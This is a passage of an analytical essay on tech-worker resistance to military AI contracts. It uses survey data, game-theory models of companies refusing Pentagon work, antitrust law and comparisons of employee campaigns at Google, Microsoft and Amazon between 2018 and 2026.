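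### What technology workers think

Protesters may not speak for their colleagues. In the best-known survey on this, Aiken and colleagues contacted about 4,000 AI professionals at American companies in spring 2020 for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Only 160 (4 per cent) replied. Of those who answered the main question, 38 per cent felt positive about working on AI projects funded by the Pentagon, nearly 40 per cent were neutral, and less than a quarter were negative, including 7 per cent who were extremely negative.

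The answers depended heavily on the work. Aiken and colleagues described one of five imaginary contracts to each respondent. Of those shown a project to predict extreme weather for American disaster relief, 86 per cent were willing to work on it. For a project to make American soldiers more effective in battle with augmented reality headsets, the share was 42 per cent, or eight of the 19 people who saw it. Even if those 19 were a perfectly random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 23 to 64 per cent. Among those shown a battlefield project, the most common response was to avoid working on it. Very few in any group said they would resign or protest publicly.

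RAND's survey, published in 2022, was larger but had an even lower response rate. It drew 1,178 replies, about 1.1 per cent of those invited, from software engineers in Silicon Valley, at defence contractors and among graduates of leading computer science departments. The survey ran from December 2020 to April 2021, according to ExecutiveGov's *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley Over Military Use*. Nearly 90 per cent of respondents thought military force was justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies against aggression. Most were comfortable with many military uses of AI, including intercepting unmanned weapons. But CSET, comparing the two surveys, found that 71 per cent were uncomfortable with AI that uses lethal force without supervision. At three large software companies, at least a third were uncomfortable with lethal uses.

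Opponents of all military work therefore seem to be a small minority, while unease about weapons that kill without supervision, one of Anthropic's red lines, is common. Neither survey is conclusive, because people with strong views may have been more likely to reply, or less willing to tell researchers what they thought, and people who are uncomfortable with the work may still do it. Both surveys also predate ChatGPT and the "any lawful use" clause.

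The evidence from 2026 consists mostly of petitions. Lee (2026) reported that 176 people from Google had signed the joint letter with OpenAI employees by the day of Anthropic's deadline. Google then employed about 187,000 people. More than 600 signed the April letter against classified work, or about 0.3 per cent of the workforce, compared with nearly 5 per cent for the Maven letter in 2018. The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* reports that the April signatories included more than 20 directors and vice presidents. Some people who did not sign presumably supported the contract, while others were afraid to sign or had never seen the letter.

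An engineer can refuse a task without majority support, but organisers who claim to speak for the staff need evidence that the staff support them. The AI professionals in the CSET survey partly agreed with the Pentagon about who should decide. They ranked national governments as most responsible for preventing harm from AI and individual researchers as least responsible. Yet only a minority trusted the American government or its military to develop AI in the public interest, while more than three quarters trusted their own employer.

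## Whether rivalry between companies makes restraint impossible: the prisoner's dilemma

An executive who shares the protesters' objections may still sign a contract because a competitor would otherwise take it. If every executive reasons this way, all the companies end up doing work that none of them wanted to do. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. People who think competition makes restraint impossible usually assume that AI companies are in one. But a fairly small change in what the companies stand to gain or lose produces a different problem, which is easier to solve.

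### Two companies and one contract

Suppose a government asks two AI companies, A and B, to drop their limits on surveillance. Each can refuse or supply. The table gives the value of each outcome, first to A and then to B. The numbers are meant to cover everything a company's leaders care about, including profit, reputation, staff morale and conscience.

| | B refuses | B supplies |
|---|---|---|
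| A refuses | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| A supplies | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

If two rival companies both refuse to supply a government with surveillance technology, they keep their limits and neither gains an advantage over the other. If only one supplies it, that company gets the money and the government's favour, while the other loses a customer and the surveillance goes ahead anyway. If both supply it, they divide the business between them and share the blame.

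A does better by supplying, whatever B does. If B refuses, A gets 5 by supplying and 4 by refusing. If B supplies, A gets 2 by supplying and 1 by refusing. Game theorists therefore say that supplying dominates. B is in the same position, so both supply and get 2, although both could have had 4 by refusing. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination failures in labour markets and AI governance, gives these as the two conditions for the dilemma: each player does best by defecting whatever the others do, yet all would be better off if everyone cooperated than if everyone defected.

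These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. They help us work out what a boycott, a threat or a law would have to change.

### What customers, governments and laws change

Suppose customers and staff punish a company that supplies when its rival refuses, cutting its gain from 5 to 3. They punish less when both companies supply, since they have no better company to move to. A now does better to refuse if B refuses, by 4 to 3, but still does better to supply if B supplies. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them may leave to chase a hare.

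A's choice now depends on p, the probability that B will refuse. Refusing is better for A when:

4p + 1(1 − p) > 3p + 2(1 − p), or p > 0.5

So A should refuse if it thinks B is more than 50 per cent likely to refuse too. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) used this kind of calculation in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* to study whether AI companies would invest enough in safety. They concluded that companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other, gain more from mutual cooperation, lose less if they cooperate and the other side doesn't, gain less from defecting while the other side cooperates, and lose more if everybody defects.

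A government can undo the effect of the backlash by penalising refusal, as the Pentagon did on a much larger scale when it labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Suppose the penalty is 1.5 for each refusal. Two companies that both refuse then get 2.5 each, and a lone refuser gets −0.5. Company A again does better by supplying whatever B does, getting 3 rather than 2.5 if B refuses and 2 rather than −0.5 if B supplies. Both companies would still rather both refuse than both supply, so the prisoner's dilemma has returned. With a penalty above 2, that preference would disappear.

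A law can also work in the opposite direction. Suppose that, in the original table without backlash or penalty, a law costs each supplier 3 in fines and liability. A lone supplier then gets 2, and two suppliers get −1 each. Each company now does better by refusing, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 2 if the other refuses, and 1 instead of −1 if the other supplies, so neither has to trust the other.

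| What A gets | Both refuse | Only A supplies | Only A refuses | Both supply | A's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | Supply |
| Backlash against a lone supplier | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | Copy B |
| Backlash, plus a penalty for refusing | 2.5 | 3 | −0.5 | 2 | Supply |
| Original numbers, plus a law against supplying | 4 | 2 | 1 | −1 | Refuse |

A pledge by itself changes what other companies expect, but not these payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, B's promise to refuse achieves nothing, because A can then take the whole contract. In the assurance game, B's promise is enough if A believes it. But a competitor cannot safely rely on a vague promise, and according to The Decoder, Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team until June 2025, thinks AI companies deliberately keep their usage terms vague so that their leaders stay flexible.

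### Repeated contracts and more companies

The same companies meet over many contracts, which gives them a reason to hold back even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each refuses until the other supplies, and supplies from then on. A company that breaks ranks gains 1 on the current contract, because it gets 5 instead of 4, but it loses 2 on every later one. Let w be the chance that each contract is followed by another. The expected number of later contracts is then w / (1 − w), and refusing pays when:

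2w / (1 − w) > 1, or w > 1/3

So the companies can keep refusing if they think another such contract is reasonably likely. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which models two AI companies deciding how fast to develop their technology, similarly finds that self-interested rivals can restrain themselves. But the companies in the model can still end up racing, even when safety work advances almost as fast as the technology can.

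Military contracts make this kind of restraint difficult. A company can't respond until it notices that a competitor has stopped refusing, and Google's own staff learned of its Pentagon deal from outside the company. One contract may also be worth far more than the ones that follow. If a lone supplier got 10 instead of 5, the companies would need at least a 75 per cent chance of another contract to keep refusing. An "any lawful use" clause makes this worse because the company sells permission for many future uses at once, which leaves fewer later chances for anyone to respond.

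The arrangement also depends on a threat to retaliate that a principled company can't make. If Anthropic refuses to supply mass surveillance because it thinks it is wrong, it won't start supplying it to punish OpenAI. OpenAI can therefore supply it without fearing that response, though it still has to worry about its customers and staff.

Repetition also gives the government a reason to punish the first refusal harshly, since the other companies are watching. Turner wrote memos urging Google's lawyers to support Anthropic in court. He argued that if Google let the threat against Anthropic stand, the government could use the same threat in every later negotiation with Google.

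Additional companies make trust harder. Suppose there are nine companies with the assurance game's payoffs, and refusing together works only if all nine do it. Each must now think it more than 50 per cent likely that the other eight will all refuse. If each of the eight is 90 per cent likely to refuse, independently of the rest, the chance that all of them do is:

0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

That is too low. Each company would have to be about 92 per cent likely to refuse before the others could safely join in.

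### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In late February 2026, as the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic approached, employees of Google and OpenAI tried to create some of this trust. In an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided", they urged their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together", as Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported. They wanted both companies to refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight.

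The organisers said they had no affiliation with any AI company or political group. They verified signatures but let people sign anonymously, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). By the evening of 26 February they had more than 160 signatures from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI. Engadget later counted over 450, almost 400 of them from Google, and about half of the signatories had given their names. Fortune (2026) put the total at nearly 900 by 10 March, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* put it at almost a thousand. Despite this growth, the signatories remained a tiny share of Google's staff.

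The signatories accused the Pentagon of making each company afraid that the other would give in, and wrote, "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand." This would be wrong in a prisoner's dilemma, where Google would gain more by supplying than by refusing even if it knew that OpenAI would refuse. Knowing where OpenAI stands helps only if Google would rather refuse alongside OpenAI than have the contract to itself, as in an assurance game. The signatories mentioned the fear of refusing alone, which leads companies to supply in both games, but not the temptation to be the only supplier, which exists only in a prisoner's dilemma.

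The signatories also had a good reason to publish the letter instead of quietly surveying colleagues. If Google privately wants to refuse, OpenAI has to know that, and Google has to know that OpenAI knows. Otherwise each may supply because it is unsure what the other expects. The signatories said they wanted to "create shared understanding and solidarity", in a passage quoted by the blogger Reece (2026). Askell and colleagues likewise argued in 2019 that common knowledge of a shared concern can be critical for starting cooperation.

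However, the employees who revealed their positions were not negotiating the deals. Sundar Pichai learned that hundreds of employees would object to a deal, but not whether Sam Altman was about to sign one. The signatures could still influence him indirectly, because a company that agrees to supply the military risks angering its staff. A week earlier, Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) had reported that executives at Google and OpenAI shared some of Anthropic's concerns and might fear a revolt by their engineers.

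The letter also left out several possible suppliers, notably xAI, which had already accepted the Pentagon's terms. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026) reports a separate appeal by unions and other groups representing workers at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft. They asked the three companies to refuse unrestricted use in any further Pentagon contracts, including those made by AI laboratories in which the companies had invested. This appeal covered more of the market, but an executive still could not be sure that no other company would supply the Pentagon on unrestricted terms.

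### The Microsoft workers' reply in 2018

Microsoft employees had faced the same problem in 2018, when they opposed the company's bid for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract, in an anonymous letter on the publishing site Medium. Medium confirmed that the writers worked at Microsoft, according to The Hill's *Microsoft employees urge company not to pursue $10 billion Pentagon contract*. To people who said that another company would take the contract, the employees replied that a "race to the bottom is not an ethical position" and that they "would ask workers at that company to do the same".

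The request to other companies' workers was a weak step towards coordination. Nobody outside Microsoft had signed, so the writers could not show that a competitor's staff would respond. The letter was also late, appearing just hours after bids were due, according to Gizmodo. Google had already dropped out, but Amazon was still competing for the contract. After Microsoft won it in 2019, Amazon challenged the award in court. The Pentagon cancelled the contract in 2021 and later split the work among four suppliers.

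The remark about a race to the bottom is a different argument, that a company should not do something wrong just because its competitors would. The table can include this argument, even though it seems to reject comparing payoffs. If A's leaders value staying out of the work at 1.5, A's payoff rises by that amount whenever it refuses. With this change to the original table, A gets 5.5 by refusing and 5 by supplying if B refuses, and 2.5 by refusing and 2 by supplying if B supplies. A therefore refuses whatever B does. So the workers were right that competition doesn't force a company to supply if its leaders care enough about not taking part.

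Microsoft's leaders did not share that view. The company said in its reply that the people who defend the country should have its best technology. Executives who believe this may think it is right to supply the technology even if every competitor refuses. An employee who wants to change their decision has to argue with them about the contract itself, because a promise from Amazon to refuse too would not change their minds.

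### Which game the companies were playing

By May 2026 eight companies had signed up for what the War Department called "lawful operational use" on its classified networks. Anthropic was the only major AI laboratory that had refused. A prisoner's dilemma would produce nearly this result, but so would an assurance game in which xAI's early acceptance had destroyed the companies' trust that others would refuse. The penalty on Anthropic could also have scared other companies into signing up.

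Or some of the companies may simply have wanted to supply. Game theorists call a game a deadlock when both players prefer defecting together to cooperating together. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses such a game. Players earn 2 each per round if both develop AI unsafely and 1 each if both are careful, so they face no dilemma in any single round. Over the whole race, however, two players who are always careful expect 59 each, while two who never are expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding a disaster. If the risk of disaster is above about 13 per cent, both would do better to be careful. Companies might similarly welcome every military contract they sign and still regret the combined result, for instance if a fatal mistake by one company's model turned the public against all of them.

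A company's reaction when a competitor refuses can help show which game it is in. In an assurance game, the refusal should make the company more willing to refuse too. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, and OpenAI announced its own deal the next day. This looks more like a prisoner's dilemma and is the best evidence for one. But OpenAI claimed to have kept the same red lines, so its leaders may not have thought they were defecting. Askell and colleagues had warned that when an agreement is unclear, there may be no clear line between cooperating and defecting. Google's decision two months later is less informative, because OpenAI and xAI were already supplying by then and Google would be expected to join them in either game.

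The face recognition pauses of 2020 fit an assurance game better than a prisoner's dilemma, because Amazon and Microsoft followed IBM within three days rather than trying to win its customers. However, they may just have been reacting to the same public anger over George Floyd's murder, and the pauses lasted without any agreement between the companies.

Google's exit from Project Maven in 2018 fits neither game if the payoffs are fixed, because a company that refuses alone does badly in both, and other companies were ready to take over the work. Protest by Google's employees must have made supplying worse for the company than refusing. By 2026 the contracts were much larger, the protests were smaller and the government was punishing refusal, so Google could sensibly make the opposite choice even with the same number of competitors.

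Conditional offers, in which a company agrees to refuse the work if its competitors do too, would be a better test. A company that simply wants the work would reject even a binding agreement. One in a prisoner's dilemma would accept a binding agreement but break an unenforceable one. One in an assurance game would keep even an unenforceable agreement if it trusted the others to do the same. None of the companies has published such an offer. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit, but contracts don't show what a company would have done if its competitors had refused. Internal memos from February 2026 might show what executives expected each other to do.

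### Different values and one willing supplier

The two companies differ in ways that a table with the same payoffs for both doesn't show. Axios' *Anthropic's Pentagon standoff signals a broader corporate pushback* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's valuation depends on its reputation as the safe alternative, and that refusing the Pentagon had brought it good publicity, particularly among technical staff. Refusing may therefore have hurt Anthropic less than it would have hurt Google, at least before the government's penalty.

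But part of that reward comes from being the only company to refuse. Suppose customers raise a lone refuser's payoff from 1 to 2.5 in the original table and nothing else changes. If B supplies, A now does better to refuse, by 2.5 to 2. If B refuses, A still does better to supply, by 5 to 4. Each company does best by choosing the opposite of what the other does, which game theorists call a game of chicken. One keeps its principles and attracts customers who admire them, while the other takes the contract. This resembles what happened in 2026, and it suggests that praising Anthropic would not by itself have led Google to refuse too.

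The government still gets its surveillance system in that case, because it needs only one supplier that is good enough, while people who want to prevent the use need every capable company to refuse. The Pentagon has also worked to keep several suppliers available. In 2025 it signed contracts of the same size with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. After the dispute, Emil Michael called relying on a single model a mistake. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying in September that about 90 per cent of the transition to other companies' models was complete. He also said that soldiers using the Maven targeting system preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude. Michael had good reason to play down the harm of losing Anthropic, but if he was even roughly right about the pace, one laboratory's refusal delayed the government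 by only months.

Turner wanted Google to take a joint position with OpenAI and Anthropic. This would have left out xAI, which he accepts would have supplied the Pentagon anyway, but he still thinks a refusal by Google would have emboldened the rest of the industry. The assurance game roughly shows when such a coalition could survive. Each member gets 4 if everyone refuses and 3 if it alone accepts the work. If xAI's supplying the Pentagon makes refusing together worth less than 3, because the work goes ahead and xAI gains ground, members do better by leaving. If refusing together is still worth more than 3, because customers and staff reward them for it, they can keep refusing without xAI. The coalition would also have left the Pentagon with fewer good models, so it might have won limits in a contract even without stopping the work.

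### Antitrust and a joint refusal

Companies that agree to refuse work together also risk breaking antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A single company can usually choose its customers, so Anthropic may turn down the Pentagon's terms. But if competitors agree to turn down the same customer, a court may treat their agreement as an illegal boycott.

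Companies that agree to refuse government work may break antitrust law even if their intentions are good. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court would not accept that competition itself was harmful. In 1990 the court ruled against lawyers in Washington who had together stopped taking new cases for poor defendants until the city raised their fees. Like the companies, these lawyers were refusing to work for a government, and they argued that higher fees would give their clients a better defence.

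AI companies that refused to support mass surveillance would have a better argument than those lawyers, because they would be giving up revenue instead of demanding more. In 1982, the Supreme Court protected a political boycott by black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, who had stopped buying from white merchants to demand equal rights. But those residents were customers, while Google and OpenAI are competing sellers. The courts do not seem to have ruled on an agreement like the one Turner had in mind, so its legality is uncertain.

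Askell and colleagues argue that companies can cooperate on safety while competing elsewhere, and they distinguish this from collusion that harms consumers. They cite the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear companies inspect each other's plants, as a fairly successful example of self-regulation. It probably succeeded partly because a government regulator can monitor the programme and punish violations. A similar scheme for military AI would need support from the government, which is also the customer that wants the limits removed and which enforces the antitrust laws through its Justice Department. Google, which was already fighting antitrust cases, would have had particular reason to be careful about coordinating with competitors.

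A safer option is for the companies to ask Congress jointly for a law, since antitrust doctrine generally protects such requests. Each company can also set and publish its own limits, because similar behaviour without an agreement does not break the law. In an assurance game, separate announcements could be enough, because each company only needs to know what the others intend. In a prisoner's dilemma, the companies would need an enforceable agreement, which carries the greatest legal risk. The employees who signed "We Will Not Be Divided" faced much less antitrust risk than their chief executives would have faced by making the same promise to each other, because the employees were expressing an opinion and were not selling anything to the Pentagon.

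## Whether workers still have leverage

The employees who signed "We Will Not Be Divided" were relying on their executives to fear a revolt, as Google's executives did in 2018. Whether executives still have reason to fear one depends on leverage, the harm that employees can credibly do to a company that ignores them. Nobody can measure that harm directly, but researchers have counted employees' actions, and a few recent campaigns are similar enough to compare.

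### 153 actions at Google and Microsoft

The broadest count of employee actions is in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide* (Abdalla, 2025), by a computer scientist at the University of Alberta. A search of an archive of American newspapers on 22 March 2025 found 11,859 articles about employees of Google and Microsoft. Two people screened the titles, which left 1,201 articles, then read those in full and kept 154. From these they extracted 153 actions. An action was anything that one or more employees did on purpose to advance a political or social aim, including lawsuits, resignations and walkouts.

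Employees mostly leaked to the press anonymously (33 actions), protested quietly inside the company through means such as petitions and forum discussions (33), and filed lawsuits (25). There were also seven public resignations in protest and one strike. The most common cause was pay, benefits and employment status, which was behind 43 actions. Palestine and military work together accounted for 22, immigration enforcement for five and policing for one, so 28 actions, or 18 per cent, concerned war, policing and border control.

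The number of reported actions peaked in the late 2010s and then fell at both companies, but this is only weak evidence that employees lost leverage. The count doesn't show which protests worked, and most of the actions had nothing to do with government contracts. Protests over Palestine did not follow the general decline, appearing in 2021 and again from 2023. Abdalla suggests that companies may have cracked down on protest, or that newspapers may have stopped covering it, but cannot tell which. News coverage is also patchy. Only about 40 per cent of the actions overlapped with those in another database, the Collective Action in Tech archive, although both showed a similar trend over time.

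### How activists rate their own methods

Abdalla also asked current and former employees who had taken part in such actions to judge 37 methods. The raters saw the methods in 74 groups of four and picked the most and least effective in each group. A method's score is the share of its appearances in which they picked it as most effective, minus the share in which they picked it as least effective. Each method appeared in about eight groups, so the five raters judged it about 40 times in total. A method picked as most effective 30 of those times and never as least effective would score 0.75.

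Experienced activists scored forming a union highest of any lawful method, and they gave striking 0.625. Resigning in public protest scored 0.3, refusing to build something scored 0.2, and resigning quietly scored lowest, at −0.75. Employees have relied heavily on petitions and similar internal protests, which scored −0.2, or worse than average.

The ranking changed when the raters considered which methods work quickly. Forming a union fell to 0.025, while refusing to build rose to 0.4. Methods with more impact usually carried more risk. Two exceptions were lobbying and leaving to build a competing product, which the raters thought fairly effective and safer than most.

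These are the opinions of very few people, only five of whom completed the full set, so the gap between resigning publicly and refusing to build is about four choices out of 40. When Abdalla split the answers into halves, both ranked the methods in nearly the same order, which means the raters agreed with one another, though they could all be wrong.

Abdalla concludes that the movement needs a more radical wing because it would make moderate activists look reasonable by comparison. But Abdalla concedes that the research on this effect is mixed, that much of it concerns political movements rather than workplaces, and that radicals who go too far can discredit everyone else.

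### How companies learned to wait

*Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) counted 150 separate actions among the entries tagged "ethics" in the Collective Action in Tech archive up to the end of 2021. Former technology workers, union organisers and a sociologist had built the archive mainly from English-language news reports. The actions included 73 letters and petitions, 13 rallies or similar gatherings, 11 protest strikes and nine attempts to create lasting bodies such as unions. The archive contained no strike by a majority of a company's staff.

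Boag and colleagues noticed that in 2017 and 2018, a vocal 1 to 3 per cent of a workforce could sometimes win by causing bad publicity. Executives did not yet know how much damage an open letter would do. Once they saw that often nothing came after the letter, they became more willing to tolerate a few weeks of bad press. A petition is mainly a warning that people may leave or stop working, and executives take it less seriously each time nobody does. This could explain why the activists in Abdalla's study thought so little of petitions.

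Boag and colleagues adopt a rule from the labour organiser Jane McAlevey: "High concession costs require high power." Workers need most of the workforce behind them to win a major concession, though a minority can win a minor one. In November 2018 more than 20,000 Google employees walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment, and three months later Google stopped forcing employees to take their complaints to private arbitration. About five times as many people walked out as had signed the Maven letter, and meeting their demands did not require Google to give up a customer.

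The archive lists single actions rather than whole campaigns, so it cannot show how much a particular letter contributed to a result. Comparing campaigns provides somewhat better evidence.

### Five campaigns since 2019

| Campaign | Demand | Employees involved | Outside exposure | Revenue at stake | Outcome | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Nimbus, Google, 2021–24 | End the cloud contract with Israel | 50 dismissed in 2024, about 0.03% of staff | Heavy news coverage of the war in Gaza | $1.2 billion, shared with Amazon | Contract continued | Nothing won |
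| Unit 8200, Microsoft, 2024–25 | Stop supplying the Israeli military | A small minority | Newspaper investigation of one surveillance system | Some services to one unit, value undisclosed | Microsoft cut off those services | No reported reversal, but the customer planned to move its data to Amazon |
| Immigration enforcement, Google, early 2026 | End work for immigration agencies | Hundreds, under 1% of staff | Two fatal shootings by federal officers | Undisclosed | No change | Nothing won |
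| Pentagon letter, Google, April 2026 | Refuse classified military work | About 600, later about 1,000 (0.3 to 0.5%) | Less than OpenAI's deal received | Pentagon contract of up to $200 million, plus future work | Google signed | Nothing won |
| Face recognition, Amazon, November 2026 | Stop sales to Israel and investigate other uses | 248, under 0.1% even of office staff | Newspaper investigation of one surveillance system | Part of Project Nimbus | No change by 20 November | Too early to judge |

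Opposition to Project Nimbus began in 2021 and grew after Israel's assault on Gaza started in October 2023. Lazare's *AI’s Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State* reports that employees held sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, and that Google fired 50 people. Google told Lazare that Nimbus serves Israeli ministries that accept its usual terms of service. The American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation that campaigns against the contract, calls this misleading because Israel dictated special terms.

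Microsoft fired Hossam Nasr and Abdo Mohamed after they organised a vigil in October 2024 for Palestinians killed in Gaza. In August 2025 journalists revealed that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls a day. The next month Microsoft cut off some of the unit's services, and in May 2026 it dismissed the general manager of its Israeli business. Nasr and Mohamed's group, No Azure for Apartheid, claimed credit for both decisions, but pointed out that most of Microsoft's sales to the Israeli military continued.

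The surveillance may also have continued. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces a report in which intelligence sources said the military planned to move the intercepted calls to Amazon's data centres. If it did, the campaign helped to end Microsoft's involvement without stopping the programme.

Google gave nothing comparable. Turner had watched the company ignore the immigration petition before he began his own campaign inside DeepMind. Nolan reported that the April letter to management gained several hundred more signatures after news of the Pentagon deal came out. But Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military. Even with 1,000 signatures, the letter had the support of only half as large a share of staff as the smallest early successes that Boag and colleagues describe.

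The Amazon petition followed a report in The Guardian on 16 November 2026, which Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition* summarises. According to the report, an Israeli military department known as Rolling Stone uploaded 3.5 million photographs to an Amazon data centre near Tel Aviv in early 2024 for analysis with Rekognition. Soldiers had routinely photographed displaced Palestinians at checkpoints in Gaza, and the technology compared those pictures with military databases. The leaked documents do not establish how accurate the matches were or whether they led to any particular arrest, according to Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition*. Amazon said it cannot see what its cloud customers do.

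A group called Amazon Worker Intifada petitioned the company to stop selling face recognition to Israel, investigate how customers including ICE use Rekognition, and protect employees who discuss the subject at work. The petition had 248 employees' signatures when an activist news site published *Amazon Worker Intifada calls on company to investigate and cease facial recognition* (Saunders, 2026), four days after The Guardian's report. One of the organisers told Saunders that Amazon had done nothing about three earlier petitions, two in 2021 with 500 and 300 signatures and one in 2023 with 1,700.

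### Layoffs and automation

A former Google employee who resigned over Project Maven told Nolan that cost-cutting and layoffs have weakened tech workers, and that companies think they may even be able to replace engineers with AI. In 2018 engineers were expensive to replace and could easily find other jobs. After layoffs, they have more to lose by protesting, and managers have more candidates to replace them.

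The large tech layoffs that began in late 2022 may have weakened later campaigns, but companies were already ignoring petitions when jobs were plentiful. In June 2022, Boag and colleagues used evidence ending in 2021 to describe how companies wait out open letters. Amazon ignored the first two petitions in 2021, when technology companies were hiring fast. In 2019, hundreds of employees at GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary that hosts software projects, asked the company to drop a contract with ICE. They failed, even with the support of more than 700 outside developers.

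Layoffs also can't explain why OpenAI and Google reacted so differently in spring 2026, because both companies' employees faced much the same job market. OpenAI amended its Pentagon contract within days, under pressure from a consumer boycott as well as from its staff. Google's deal came two months later and got much less attention. A DeepMind researcher thought the company was hoping that "people have moved on".

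AI has begun replacing workers too recently for these campaigns to show how it affects employees' leverage. The same researcher told Nolan that automation was already reducing headcounts and making it harder for employees to put pressure on their companies from inside. Automation probably threatens engineers who adapt a finished model for a customer sooner than those who design the next one. If so, employees who work directly on a government contract will lose leverage first.

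### Closed forums and dismissals

Employees can also lose leverage because they cannot find each other. The former employee who spoke to Nolan said that after Maven, Google shut down its internal social network and many of its internal mailing lists. In March 2025 the networking equipment maker Cisco banned company-wide discussion of the "Middle East conflict" and, Lazare reports, immediately fired an employee who challenged the rule.

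Some Google employees did not know about the April letter, so its number of signatures partly reflects how hard it was to organise. Turner's petition had drawn about 250 names from a much smaller part of the company. But he began with colleagues who already agreed with him, so his success does not show how many others would have signed if asked.

Fear probably kept the number down too. Sofia Liguori told the BBC that people at Google feared retaliation and damage to their careers, according to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of the BBC's report. Google responded that it has safe channels for raising concerns and strict policies against retaliation.

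Dismissing protesters did not protect Microsoft from having to act on Unit 8200. Nasr and Mohamed kept organising after they lost their jobs, as did some of the people Google dismissed in 2024. (Whether such dismissals are legal is a separate question.)

### Contracts that forbid withdrawal, and rivals that have signed

The Israeli contracts allow the closest comparison. Microsoft, Google and Amazon all sold cloud services to the same government during the same war, and a small minority of employees protested at each company. Google and Microsoft both dismissed protesters, but of the three companies, only Microsoft withdrew any services.

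One difference between Microsoft and Amazon was their contracts. Microsoft's Brad Smith could say that the company did not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and Microsoft could then enforce that rule. Amazon's Nimbus contract reportedly forbids the company to suspend Israel's use. According to Abdalla, one way companies have adapted to protest is through clauses that prevent cancellation under pressure from workers. Israel also added unusual "controls" to the Nimbus contract in case a foreign court demanded its data, according to an investigation republished by Transcend (2025).

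If the ban on suspending service holds, protest has little chance of succeeding until the contract comes up for renewal. But the ban suggests that employees once had leverage, because the customer would have had no reason to bargain for it if it hadn't taken the threat of protest seriously.

The companies also faced different evidence. Journalists had described exactly what Unit 8200 was doing with Azure, whereas Google's employees could mostly point to what Nimbus made possible. Amazon is a better test of whether the contract is the obstacle. In 2024 the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Amazon's servers held intelligence that had occasionally helped to confirm air strikes in Gaza, and Amazon kept the contract. The report on Rekognition is even closer to the Microsoft case, since it describes one product and the surveillance of a whole population. If Amazon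 again does nothing, the contract will look more likely to be the obstacle, though Amazon may simply want the business.

Executives tend to overstate how much willing rivals constrain them. A rival limits what a withdrawal achieves, but a company can still withdraw, as Microsoft did when it cut off Unit 8200 even though Amazon could take over the data. Google's position in April 2026 was harder because competitors had already accepted the Pentagon's terms and the government was punishing Anthropic for refusing them.

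### Causes that the comparison cannot separate

Microsoft's partial withdrawal was easier because the evidence was specific, the contract left the company free to act, and the lost business was small. Any of these might have been decisive, and it's hard to say how much the employees contributed. They had protested for more than a year without such a result, which came within weeks of the newspaper investigation. Amazon's Ring dropped its police partnership after a public backlash without any known staff campaign, so outside pressure can be enough when the company gives up little. Still, the internal protests may have made Microsoft's executives more willing to act on the journalists' findings.

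Several things could explain Google's refusal in April. By then the company had closed its forums and dismissed protesters, the industry had shed jobs, competitors had signed, and the government was threatening companies that would not. Google might still have refused if any one of these had been absent.

The comparison also can't show whether large protests still work, because there has not been one over a government contract since 2018. In every campaign since then with a known count, fewer than 1 per cent of the company's staff took part. Nearly 5 per cent of Google's employees signed the Maven letter, and the same share of its workforce today would be about 9,000 people. The recent failures show that companies can ignore a few hundred signatures, but whether they could ignore 9,000 is untested. If dismissals and closed forums now make a campaign of that size impossible to organise, the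 fall in numbers may itself be part of the loss of leverage.

Some organisers have reached a similar conclusion. Gabi Schubiner of No Tech for Apartheid, which opposes Nimbus from inside Google and Amazon, told Lazare that the group now focuses on recruiting many workers who could withhold their labour, because companies find its other forms of pressure "relatively easy" to resist. Nasr also wants a union with majority support, but does not think the campaign can wait for one while the war continues.

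Noam Perry, a researcher at the American Friends Service Committee, told Lazare that a boycott that fails against its target can still persuade other companies to stay out of the controversy. This is plausible but very hard to check, because a contract that a company never sought leaves no record.

### Scarce researchers and a wary Pentagon

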